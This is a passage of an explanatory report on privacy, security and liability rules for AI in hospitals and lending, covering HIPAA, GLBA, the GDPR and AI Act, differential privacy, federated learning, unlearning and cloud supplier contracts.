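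In January 2025 HHS proposed to remove most of this flexibility by requiring hospitals to encrypt patient data, use multi-factor authentication and test their defences regularly. The final rule is no longer on the department's agenda, and the EHR Association, which represents makers of health-record software, does not expect one before July 2027 (*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026). The association objects that the proposal demanded encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The objection is reasonable, but a law that named a standard might continue to require it after it was no longer secure.

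HHS enforces the existing HIPAA rule. In June 2026 HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee health plans of Spencer Gifts, a retailer, after investigating a ransomware attack. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but Californians can sue under the CMIA for $1,000 each if a provider negligently releases their medical information. However, courts have required proof that an unauthorised person viewed the information.

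Lenders face firmer security requirements. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, issued under GLBA, requires a non-bank lender to put a qualified person in charge of security and assess its risks in writing. The lender must encrypt customer data and require multi-factor authentication, unless the person in charge approves an adequate alternative. It must also run a penetration test every year and scan for weaknesses every six months, unless it monitors its systems continuously. Lenders with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these duties. Banks follow similar guidelines from their own regulators.

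In 2020 the FTC accused Ascension Data & Analytics, a mortgage-data company, of breaking the Safeguards Rule by failing to supervise a contractor that had left borrowers' documents on an unprotected cloud server, and Ascension settled the case.

GLBA's privacy rules are much weaker than its security rules. A lender must explain how it shares customers' data and let customers opt out of some sharing with unrelated companies, but GLBA gives borrowers no general right to see, correct or delete the data the lender holds. California's financial privacy law is stricter and generally requires customers' consent before a lender shares their data with unrelated companies.

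### Do the exemptions prevent duplication or leave gaps?

TrueVault's *CCPA Exemptions HIPAA, GLBA, and FCRA* gives the usual argument that the exemptions avoid interfering with federal rules and burdening companies twice. Without them, a hospital might have to follow two deadlines for giving patients their records, and a lender might need two largely overlapping sets of security checks. The argument is weaker for the right to deletion, because the CCPA already lets companies keep data that another law requires them to keep.

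California's exemptions are also narrower than those of many other states. Cozen O'Connor's *Entity-Level vs. Data-Level Exemptions in the New State Privacy Laws* lists nine states, including Texas and Virginia, whose laws exempted whole financial and health organisations. Such a law would also exempt the bank's recruitment software and the lender's website tracking.

The argument against the exemptions is that federal law often lacks the right the CCPA would have provided. Suppose an applicant earns $6,200 a month, but the lender's software misreads the payslip as $2,600 and refuses the loan. The FCRA's dispute process does not help because the credit bureau's file is correct. GLBA provides no right to correction, and the CCPA's right does not apply. The lender must give the main reasons for the refusal, so the applicant may learn that the lender considered their income too low and guess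 what happened. But if the lender ignores their complaint, they have no clear right to a correction or a human review.

The GDPR would cover this applicant and all four cases. It applies to public hospitals and small apps as well as banks, and to the browsing data a lender holds as well as its loan files. Permitted uses vary with the kind of data, but the rights to see and correct it generally do not depend on which industry holds it. A European with the misread payslip could demand a correction and have a human review the refusal.

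The case for the exemptions is therefore good for security, where the Safeguards Rule already requires most of what a California audit would check, but weak for automated decisions, because neither HIPAA nor GLBA gives anyone a right to human review. California could probably do more, since both federal laws generally allow states to add stronger protections, although the FCRA overrides some state rules on credit reports. The state could keep the exemptions but give everyone who is refused a loan the right to appeal to a person. For the example lender with 1,000 applications a week, that would take about 20 hours of staff time.

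## When do accuracy, robustness and privacy conflict?

A measure that helps a developer meet one duty can make another harder to meet. For example, more data usually make a model more accurate, but the GDPR requires organisations to use no more than they need. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from a few exceptions, one of which concerns tests for bias. A lender therefore can't excuse a privacy breach by saying that its model needed the data to be accurate.

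### Can a developer test for bias without collecting sensitive data?

To check whether a model works equally well for different groups, a developer needs data on enough people from each group and must know who belongs to which. A lender that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity can't measure whether its model refuses good borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another. This can happen even if the model doesn't use ethnicity, because other inputs, such as an address, may be closely related to it.

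The lender can compare results by age or sex on an ordinary legal ground, since the GDPR does not class either as sensitive. Comparing them by ethnicity, religion or health requires an exception. The AI Act originally provided one only for developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, replacing that exception with a new article that also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI. The regulation's preamble calls the detection of bias a "substantial public interest", which ties the permission to an existing exception in the GDPR. The lender can rely on the new article now, before its high-risk duties begin.

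Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and it documents that access.
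- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The National Law Review reports that Europe's data-protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for strict necessity and clear limits. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but for everyone else the article only gives permission.

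Two of the conditions may get in the way of good testing. The ban on sharing can make small groups hard to test, because one hospital may have only a handful of relevant patients. Hospitals could count their own errors in each group and share only the totals, if the totals were large enough not to identify anyone. The duty to delete can cause problems when there is drift, because a bias that a lender has corrected may return when its applicants change. The lender would then have to collect the data again, and many applicants may decline to answer.

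American law is more restrictive for most consumer loans. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race or religion, with exceptions for mortgages and for tests that a lender runs on itself.

### How much accuracy does differential privacy cost?

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. If an attacker can tell that a patient's scan was in a cancer clinic's training set, the attacker learns that the patient probably had cancer. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, usually during training.

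Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one person's record, M the training procedure and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. δ (delta) allows a small probability that the limit fails, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records. If δ is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person was in the data by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 2,981 when ε is 8.

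| Attacker's estimate before seeing the model | Highest possible estimate afterwards, ε = 1 | Highest possible estimate afterwards, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |

So ε = 8 guarantees very little. But real attacks are usually much weaker than the worst case, and *Where to Intervene* (2026) notes that even an ε of 10 or 20 can make attacks less successful in practice.

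In the usual method, the developer calculates a small change to the model from each person's record, caps the size of each change, adds the changes up and adds noise to the total. Suppose each patient can contribute at most 1 unit and the noise is typically about 50 units. The noise hardly matters if 1,000 patients with a common disease change the model in the same direction, but it outweighs the combined contribution of ten patients with a rare disease, which is at most 10 units.

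The largest test on chest X-rays is by Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They used 591,884 images from five collections and found that the accuracy lost through private training depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

| What the model learned from first | AUC without privacy | AUC with ε of 1 or less |
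|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 |

The privacy guarantee in the third row, where the loss of accuracy looks modest, covers only the later training. It doesn't protect the 153,255 X-rays used at the start, which also came from patients. The last row is the fairer figure for a developer that wants to protect everybody, but even there ε was about 8 for the first group of patients.

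*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that performance generally stayed close to normal at looser privacy settings (ε between 5 and 10) but often fell sharply when ε was about 1. In one study of patient data in tables, the AUC was 0.98 without differential privacy, 0.92 at ε = 10 and 0.70 at ε = 1. The review shares several authors with the X-ray study.

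Results for credit are less consistent. *FSL-BDP* (2026) measured how well models ranked borrowers by how soon they would default, on the same scale as the AUC. Differential privacy lowered the score from 0.674 to 0.610 on loans from the American platform LendingClub, removing more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. On small-business loans, the score fell from 0.748 to 0.696. The results table omits ε, though the study tested values from 0.5 to 10.

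By contrast, *A Consumer Centred Investigation of Differentially Private Risk Assessment Models* (Pena, 2024) found a negligible loss at some levels of privacy. Part of the difference may be due to Pena using models based on decision trees, while *FSL-BDP* used neural networks. Pena concluded that most British borrowers would notice nothing, but that people close to a lender's cut-off could be refused because of the noise added to protect privacy. The borrowers Pena consulted had mixed views, but tended to care more about better financial options than about protecting their data.

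Small groups could lose more accuracy than the average suggests. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an example based on predicting reoffending, in which ε = 1 cuts accuracy from 82% to 77% for the majority and from 79% to 68% for the minority. The X-ray results show a smaller gap. With the best starting point, the AUC fell by 5.9 points in the worst-served group, usually patients aged 70 or over, and by 5.1 points overall. Mohammadi and colleagues found that most medical studies did not report results by subgroup.

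*Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) reports that a model can satisfy both differential privacy and a fairness target with only a limited loss of accuracy. But the fairness target is equal rates of favourable predictions across groups, and a lender could meet it by approving equal shares of two groups while making far more mistakes in one of them.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires differential privacy or sets a value for ε. The UK ICO's *Case study* of a bank that wants to share regional trends presents differential privacy as one way to anonymise data. A developer therefore has to justify its own balance between privacy and accuracy, and should publish ε, δ and the results for each group alongside the overall accuracy.

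### Can hospitals train a model together without trusting one another?

Pooling records would help small hospitals and lenders, but privacy law and competition often prevent it. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends back an improved model.

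Training a shared model without pooling lenders' data can work almost as well as pooling it. *FedIncome* (2026) divided more than a million LendingClub loans among 50 simulated lenders, one per state, to predict borrowers' incomes. The shared model explained 60.8% of the variation in income, compared with 61.9% for a model trained on all the loans together. The smaller lenders gained most from the shared model.

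However, *Aegis* (2026) describes attacks in which the server reconstructs patients' images from the updates. *FPLIER* (2026) distinguishes two common defences by what they hide. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, and differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the sum or the finished model.

Both defences also hide sabotage. Suppose five hospitals send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10. The average is −1.2, so one corrupt hospital has reversed the direction of learning. A server that discards the highest and lowest values before averaging gets 0.97, which is about right. But it can't discard anything if it receives only the sum. If each hospital has added noise of about 10 to its update, −10 no longer stands out.

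Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, simulated this with 20 institutions, five of them corrupt. The data were artificial, and 30% of cases belonged to the class the model was meant to detect. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Corrupt institutions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 0.722 |
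| Plain averaging | 5 | 0.030 |
| Privacy noise only | 5 | 0.024 |
| Discarding extreme values | 5 | 0.393 |
| Discarding extreme values, with privacy noise | 5 | 0.119 |

The combined defence was right in 65% of cases, worse than the 70% for a model that never raised a warning. Its privacy protection was also weak. Nayak's formula gives an ε of about 9, but this is based on each institution taking part in one round out of 20 on average. All of them took part in every round, so the true ε must be much higher.

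Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, argue that part of this conflict is unavoidable. They cite a proof about the simplest version of the task, estimating an average. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error must be at least:

η/ε² + d/(ε²n) + ηG²

Here η is the share of corrupt participants, n the number of participants, d the number of values in each update and G² a measure of how much honest participants differ. The first term captures the conflict between accuracy, robustness and privacy. If the hospitals halve ε, they can tolerate only a quarter as many corrupt participants for the same error from that term. The last term does not depend on ε, so even without noise a corrupt participant can hide among honest hospitals whose patients differ.

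The proof assumes that participants trust nobody, so each must add its own noise before sending anything. If they trust the server, it can discard extreme values before adding noise once. Hospitals that sign contracts with one another may find trusting the server reasonable.

Computing power is a further limit. One method nearly achieves the lowest possible error, but its running time grows with the cube of d, the number of model parameters, and exponentially with the number of saboteurs. Its inventors tested it on a model with 69 parameters and seven participants. A simple credit model might be that small, but the main X-ray model in Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study has 49.5 million parameters.

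Allouah and colleagues think that, in practice, groups of hospitals tend to choose privacy and speed over robustness. They cite an experiment in which corrupting 10% of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia model's accuracy from 85% to below chance. A hospital that tested the shared model on its own patients would notice such a drop, but it would probably miss a hidden trigger, such as a mark on the image that makes the model classify the lungs as healthy.

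Training a model to resist manipulated images can also weaken privacy. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal found that such training made it up to 4.5 times easier, by their measure, to tell who was in the training data. Developers train these models to give the same answer for slightly altered copies of each training image. The models' answers therefore change unusually little when those images are altered, and an attacker can look for that stability.

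Article 15 of the AI Act requires protection against all these attacks but has no rule for cases where one defence weakens another, so the developer has to test the defences together.

### What happens to a model when someone asks for deletion?

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased if, for example, they withdraw their consent or the organisation no longer needs the data. Exceptions cover data that the organisation must keep by law, some public-health purposes, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. A hospital will usually have to keep a patient's X-ray in the medical record, but a vendor that trained its next product on a copy, with the patient's consent, has a much weaker case for keeping the copy.

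The article does not mention trained models. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. Otherwise, people's rights may extend to the model. The Board added that an authority could order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or even the model. In 2021, the American FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures.

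The surest way to remove a person's influence is to retrain the model without their data. Removing one image in 100,000 will hardly change overall accuracy, but the maker of a medical device has to show that the new model still works. Deleting test data can matter more, because it makes estimates of performance less precise. In the earlier example of an X-ray tool that found 18 of 20 cancers in patients under 50, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 70% to 97%. If half of those patients withdrew and the tool had found nine of the remaining ten cancers, the interval would run from 60% to 98%.

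Researchers have looked for faster ways to make a model "unlearn" deleted data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one model. In their tests, this made unlearning 4.6 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.5 times faster on pictures of house numbers. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. With ten parts, ten random requests will on average affect between six and seven of them. Each model is also trained on fewer examples, which could hurt accuracy on rare diseases.

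Other methods adjust the finished model to approximately cancel a person's influence. They are faster, but it is hard to prove that they worked. Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that common tests overestimated the privacy of these methods, because an attack tailored to each person's record could find traces that a general attack missed.

Differential privacy is another way to handle deletion requests. If ε is small, the model is already close to what it would have been without any one person's data, so there is little to unlearn. But the guarantee weakens as more people ask for deletion, and for ten people together an ε of 1 becomes 10. It is also unclear whether a regulator would accept this in place of deletion, so the safest course for a developer is to collect requests, retrain at fixed intervals and stop using the deleted records in the meantime.

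### Does explaining a score make it easier to copy or cheat?

A lender's letter explaining a decision in terms of debts and income would also help a competitor copy the lender's model, and exact scores would help even more. A logistic regression with 12 inputs has 13 unknown numbers, so anyone who could obtain exact probabilities for 13 well-chosen applications could calculate them all. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on commercial services in 2016. A lender can make copying harder by rounding its scores and limiting repeated applications.

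Explanations can also help applicants cheat. An applicant who learns that their debts were €2,000 too high could repay that much, which would reduce the risk. Or they could borrow €2,000 from a cousin, pay off a credit card and apply again. The lender would see less debt, although the applicant owed just as much. If many people did this, recorded debt would become a worse predictor for everyone.

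In the EU, an authority or court weighs these interests case by case. The American rules avoid much of the problem by requiring lenders to disclose less. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must name the factors that counted against an applicant but need not explain how or why they counted. For example, it can cite "existing debts" without mentioning the €2,000. This protects the scoring formula better but gives the applicant less to check or act on.

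The argument from cheating is strong for fraud detection, where criminals will study every clue, but weaker for credit scores, because most people already know that debts and late payments count against them. A lender can also choose inputs that are hard to fake, such as an average balance over six months instead of today's balance, but it then has to collect more data.

### Which conflicts could better methods solve?

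Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable under strict differential privacy, because a model that barely depends on any one person can't learn much from a group of five. But much of the loss in current systems comes from the methods. For the X-ray model first trained on other chest X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cut the loss at ε of 1 or less by about half on both collections they tested, by training only a small set of added parameters. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) found that a private model with an AUC of 0.745 had internal features from which a simple classifier could reach 0.825, so the model had learned useful information that its own predictions didn't use.

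Privacy and defenses against poisoning also conflict mathematically, but only if the participants trust nobody. Cryptography may let a server check hidden updates without reading them. Deleting someone's data is mainly a problem of cost, because retraining the model without it always works. Tests for bias will always require some knowledge of who belongs to which group, and any truthful explanation reveals something about the model. Better techniques can reduce the exposure in both cases, but legislators still have to decide how much is acceptable.

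Some measures serve several duties at once. Correcting a debt that a credit bureau wrongly lists as unpaid protects the borrower and gives the lender's model more accurate data. Dropping unnecessary data can make a model more robust, as with the hip-fracture system that relied on hospital routines instead of the X-ray. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, which limits the damage from a single poisoned one. It also improved calibration in the X-ray study. For the model first trained on other chest X-rays, the average gap between predicted and actual disease rates fell from 17 percentage points to 8, although the model ranked patients less well.

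Fairer scores can also be more profitable. Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without sacrificing performance* describes a study that compared three ways of adjusting a credit model. The method designed to equalise performance between groups of borrowers almost eliminated the gaps and earned lenders the most, even though it lowered predictive scores for some groups. It identified people whom lenders had been refusing because their financial histories were incomplete, rather than because they were likely to default.

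## Who is responsible when the model runs in a cloud?

An X-ray or a loan application may pass through several companies before anyone sees a result. Data-protection law gives most of these companies their own duties and lets them divide much of the work by contract. Medical-device law holds the device maker responsible for the result, and credit law holds the lender responsible, even if a supplier caused an error in it.

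### Who is in the chain?

The hospital sends its X-rays to the device maker, which rents servers from a cloud host. The maker may have built its tool on another company's image model, which makes four parties. The online lender built its own model and needs only a cloud host, but many lenders buy scores from a specialised firm that has its own cloud host. For lending, the table shows this longer chain.

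| Party | GDPR | US privacy law | Device or credit law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Controller | Covered entity (HIPAA) | User | Deployer |
| Device maker | Processor | Business associate (HIPAA) | Manufacturer | Provider |
| Maker's cloud host | Sub-processor | Business associate (HIPAA) | Supplier | Possibly a supplier |
| Supplier of the underlying model | None, or sub-processor | None, or business associate | Supplier | Supplier |
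| Lender | Controller | Business (CCPA) | Creditor | Deployer |
| Scoring firm | Processor or controller | Service provider (CCPA) | Supplier or credit bureau | Provider |
| Scoring firm's cloud host | Processor or sub-processor | Service provider (CCPA) | None | Possibly a supplier |

A sub-processor is a company that a processor hires. A business associate is HIPAA's name for a company that handles patient data for a hospital or another business associate.

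Some companies' data-protection roles depend on how the service is set up. If the device maker downloads the underlying model and runs it on its own rented servers, the model's supplier never receives the X-rays and has no data-protection duties for them. If the maker sends every image to the supplier's servers, the supplier handles patient data too. A scoring firm that only runs a model on the lender's instructions is a processor, while a credit bureau like SCHUFA is a controller because it decides what data to collect and how to score it.

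### How does data-protection law divide the work?

Article 28 of the GDPR lets a controller use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of protecting the data. Their contract must require the processor to follow documented instructions, secure the data, help the controller respond to people's requests about their data, allow audits, and return or delete the data when the service ends. The processor needs the controller's written permission to hire a sub-processor, which must accept the same duties.

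According to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), a controller, here the hospital, should always have the name, address and contact person of every company that handles the data, including every sub-processor down the chain, however low the risk. The device maker should supply this list and keep it up to date. If the hospital approves each sub-processor separately, its silence counts as a refusal. If it gives general permission, the maker must announce changes early enough for the hospital to object.

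How closely the hospital must check these companies depends on the risk, which is usually high for health data. The hospital may rely on what the maker tells it unless the information looks incomplete or doubtful. It doesn't have to read every contract between the maker and its suppliers, but the EDPB expects it to check a sample. The EDPB also warns that contract clauses can't by themselves show that a company has put the protections in place.

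If the cloud host breaks its obligations, the maker is liable to the hospital, but the hospital remains responsible under the GDPR for choosing that chain of suppliers. An injured patient can claim the full damages from any controller or processor that is partly responsible for the harm, and that party can then recover part of the money from the others.

HIPAA uses a similar chain of contracts, called business associate agreements. Cloud hosts used to argue that they didn't need one if they stored only encrypted records and had no key. HHS rejected this argument in 2016 because encryption hides records but doesn't stop a host from losing or damaging them. The law firm ZwillGen (2016) quotes HHS as saying that lacking a key "does not exempt" a host.

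When the host can't read the data, the two sides can split the security work. Bricker's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* gives the example of a customer that controls who can log in while the host handles encryption. But assigning a task to one side does not free the other from responsibility for security. HealthWorks Collective notes that the host must still guard against intruders even if the customer manages its users' passwords.

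Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* reports that a host that stores patient data must follow HIPAA even if it hasn't signed an agreement with the hospital. The hospital also breaks the rules if it has no agreement. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle an investigation that found, among other failings, that it had stored more than 3,000 patients' data on a cloud server without such an agreement.

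California requires a contract too, though only for data the CCPA covers, such as a lender's records of website visitors. The contract must state the specific purposes for processing the data and forbid the host from selling it. The host must tell the business within five business days if it can no longer meet its obligations. Without such a contract, the host is legally a "third party" rather than a "service provider", and giving it data may count as a sale. A business that never enforces the contract or uses its right to audit may lose the defense that it didn't know about a violation.

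### When does a supplier use the data for itself?

The three laws differ most on whether a supplier may improve its own products with a customer's data.

Under the GDPR, a supplier that makes decisions reserved for a controller becomes a controller itself, with all of a controller's duties. According to a summary of the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on the legal-news site Mondaq, a processor may decide practical matters such as hardware and security measures, but only a controller may decide which data to use, for how long and who has access.

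Some suppliers try to remain processors by having the contract describe their reuse of customer data as the customer's own instruction. Amazon's terms for several ready-made AI services, including text extraction and speech recognition, have allowed it to improve its models with customers' content unless they opt out. Such wording does not settle whether the supplier is a processor, because the parties' roles depend on what they actually do. A hospital that never noticed the clause can hardly have decided why and how Amazon would use its patients' data. Hospitals should opt out before sending any images.

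HIPAA lets a business associate use patient data only as its agreement and the Privacy Rule allow. But the agreement may permit the device maker to remove patients' identities from the data, after which HIPAA no longer applies to it. California law is more permissive, because a service provider may use the data to improve its service to a business even if the contract doesn't mention this, as long as it doesn't use the data to perform services for anyone else.

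### Who answers for a wrong result?

Medical device law makes the manufacturer responsible for a missed cancer and requires it to control its suppliers. None of these privacy contracts places that responsibility on a cloud host.

In February 2026 the FDA adopted ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, as the core of its quality rules. A maker must choose suppliers that can meet its requirements and check them in proportion to the risk. Where applicable, it must also get suppliers to agree in writing to report relevant changes before making them. The FDA's rules do not apply to companies that make only components, so the agency influences a cloud host mainly through the maker. The MDR also requires makers to control their suppliers, and it lets notified bodies inspect those suppliers without warning.

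Software from outside raises a particular problem, because its developers may not have followed the medical industry's standards. Device makers call it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, the maker must:

- specify what the component has to do and what hardware it needs
- test it as part of the device
- follow the bugs that its developers publish
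- assess the risks of the component and of any changes to it.

Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, argue that another company's AI model is also SOUP, whether the maker builds it into its product, calls it as an online service or loads it as a file while the product is running. They want suppliers to document the model's training data, design and outputs, and to provide test data where possible. This is sensible but optimistic, because the supplier of a large general-purpose model may refuse to say much about its training data. The maker would then have to rely on its own tests.

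Lenders are in much the same position as device makers. Under Regulation B, a lender may buy a scoring system that uses applicants' age, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails this validation, the lender can no longer treat it as statistically sound, even if it works for other lenders. The lender must also give refused applicants the true reasons, so it needs a scoring firm that will supply them. Federal regulators' 2023 guidance for banks covers the whole relationship with a supplier, from choosing it to ending the contract, and states that outsourcing does not reduce the bank's responsibility.

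The EU has more specific rules for banks' contracts. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms. Their contracts with technology suppliers must set out both sides' rights and duties in a single written document (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, 2022). The contracts must also provide for termination rights and cooperation with the authorities (same chapter of DORA, published by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

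Contracts for "critical or important functions", which may well include deciding who gets a loan, need additional terms. The Art of Service, a publisher of compliance summaries, lists measurable service targets, tests of the supplier's emergency plans, unrestricted rights to inspect and audit, and a transition period if the bank leaves. DORA covers only technology, so a bank that hired an outside firm to hear loan appeals by telephone would instead follow new guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes.

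DORA's list of financial firms does not include companies that only make consumer loans with their own money. The online lender could therefore score as many people as a bank without having to get any of these terms from its cloud host, unless national law extends the rules to it.

The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for its accuracy. Under Article 25, the provider and any company that supplies components or services for the system must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear whether a company that only rents out servers counts as a supplier. These duties will take effect at the same time as the other duties for high-risk systems.

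### What if a supplier changes something?

Suppose the X-ray tool runs on a platform that the cloud host maintains. The maker changes nothing, but the host installs a new image-processing library that shrinks images slightly differently before the model reads them.

The maker first has to find out about a change. This is easy if it packages the library with its own software, because the old version stays until the maker replaces it. It is much harder with a shared platform or an online model, which the supplier can change at any time. A host with thousands of customers may not even know that a medical device depends on the library, so the maker needs its own way to detect changes. For example, it could run 100 stored X-rays through the live tool every night and compare the scores with the expected ones. Any difference beyond rounding would mean that something had changed.

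Next, the maker has to test the device again. Suppose it has 10,000 stored X-rays, 200 of which show cancer:

| | Old library | New library |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 180 | 182 |
| False alarms | 980 | 1,270 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 91% |
| Specificity | 90% | 87% |

Sensitivity is slightly better, but radiologists would receive 25% more flags. Running both versions on the same images also shows which results changed. The net gain of two cancers might come from the new version finding five that the old one missed and missing three that the old one found. The maker should look closely at those three. The maker then records the new version, the test results and the effect on its risk analysis.

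A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA's advance permission for listed changes, will often not help when the cloud host updates a software library. A plan to retrain the model for new scanners doesn't cover a new library. Even a plan that lists library updates requires the maker to test each one before release, and here the host released the update before the maker had tested it. To benefit from a plan, the maker has to control when updates reach the live device.

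Without a plan, an update that only improves security and leaves performance unchanged normally needs no new FDA submission, but one that adds this many false alarms might. In this example, the best course is probably to restore the old library and tell the hospitals what happened. If the faulty version put patients at risk, this correction may count as a recall that the maker must report. In Europe, the maker may have to involve its notified body, and under the AI Act a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment.

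An old library with a dangerous security flaw is the difficult case, because Section 524B requires a quick fix while good practice requires the maker to test it first. A maker that keeps its test images and expected results ready can do both in hours. One that has to assemble them first must either leave the device insecure in the meantime or release the fix untested.

The hospital can do little of this work itself, but it may be the first to notice the extra flags. The AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the systems' instructions, and to tell the maker about risks. A hospital that substantially modifies the tool will take over the maker's duties under the Act.

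Credit scores are just as vulnerable. Suppose a model uses the number of months since an applicant's last late payment and leaves the field blank for people who have always paid on time. A new version of a data library reads blanks as zero, so the model treats these applicants as if they had missed a payment this month. The lender refuses them and gives "recent late payment" as the reason. As with Equifax's coding error, their credit files are correct, so they have no error in them to dispute.

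No regulator has to approve such an update in advance, and a lender outside bank supervision may have no explicit duty to test it. DORA does require a bank's supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service targets. But if those targets cover only speed and availability, a supplier can meet them while returning wrong scores. According to ISO Docs' *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, DORA's contract terms are meant to keep financial firms in full control of developments at their suppliers. To keep that control over a scoring model, a bank should add a target for the scores themselves, such as no unexplained change on a fixed set of test applications.

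### Do the cloud companies' standard contracts meet these duties?

The large cloud companies publish "shared responsibility" models that divide security duties between them and their customers. Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware and the software that divides machines among customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, including its data, its access settings and, on rented machines, the operating system. The cloud company takes on more of these duties when the customer rents finished software instead of machines.

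The next table compares typical standard terms with the duties of a device maker or lender.

| Duty | What the host usually offers | What remains for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the servers | A promise, and reports by outside auditors | Checking that the reports cover the services it uses |
| Approve sub-processors | An online list and often 30 days' notice | Leaving the service if it objects |
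| Audit | The outside auditors' reports in place of a visit | Negotiating for more |
| Protect patient data under HIPAA | A standard agreement for listed services | Using only those services, with the right settings |
| Learn of changes | Long notice before a feature disappears, but often none before a routine update | Fixing versions where possible, and testing |
| Ensure accurate results | Nothing | Everything |

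The terms fit the privacy duties fairly well, because the cloud companies wrote them with the GDPR and HIPAA in mind, but they fit device and credit law badly. Thirty days may be enough to object to a new sub-processor, but it is rarely enough to move a medical device to another host and validate it there. The cloud companies also usually limit their liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year, which could be far less than the cost of a recall.

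Technical options can solve part of the problem where the contract doesn't. For example, Microsoft lets customers of its hosted language models choose between automatic upgrades and staying on one version until Microsoft retires it. A device maker should always choose to stay on one version. It still has to validate a replacement before the retirement date, so its schedule depends partly on the supplier's.

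### Can small customers check their suppliers?

A rural hospital can't negotiate with a cloud host the way a large bank can. When the European Data Protection Board consulted on its guidelines on controllers and processors in 2020, noyb complained of seeing more and more "standard contracts" that reflected the imbalance of power. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), an association of technology companies, instead argued that the rules should not make standard terms harder to use, because many small firms are neither willing nor able to carry out audits.

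According to Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, the Board does not accept weak bargaining power as an excuse for a controller to agree to terms that break the GDPR. This protects patients in theory, but a small hospital that cannot negotiate lawful terms must find another supplier or break the law. Even with good terms, a customer may see little of a provider's security controls or its suppliers. Liber (2026) notes in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* that such limited insight is common among customers of cloud software.

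One response is certification, in which an independent auditor examines the host once and thousands of customers rely on the result. Under the GDPR, approved codes of conduct and certificates count as evidence of sufficient guarantees, but not as proof. HHS (2017) is stricter, as it does not recognise private certifications of HIPAA compliance and expects hospitals and their contractors to ensure their own compliance. Under DORA, banks may use certificates and share the cost of an audit, but they may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical functions. The smallest firms can let the supplier appoint an independent party to do the checking.

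Certification works well for the security of buildings and servers. These are the same for every customer, so five hundred hospitals would learn little by each inspecting the same data centre. But an auditor who certifies the data centre has not tested whether the X-ray tool finds cancer, and a certificate issued in January does not cover a software library that the host installed in March.

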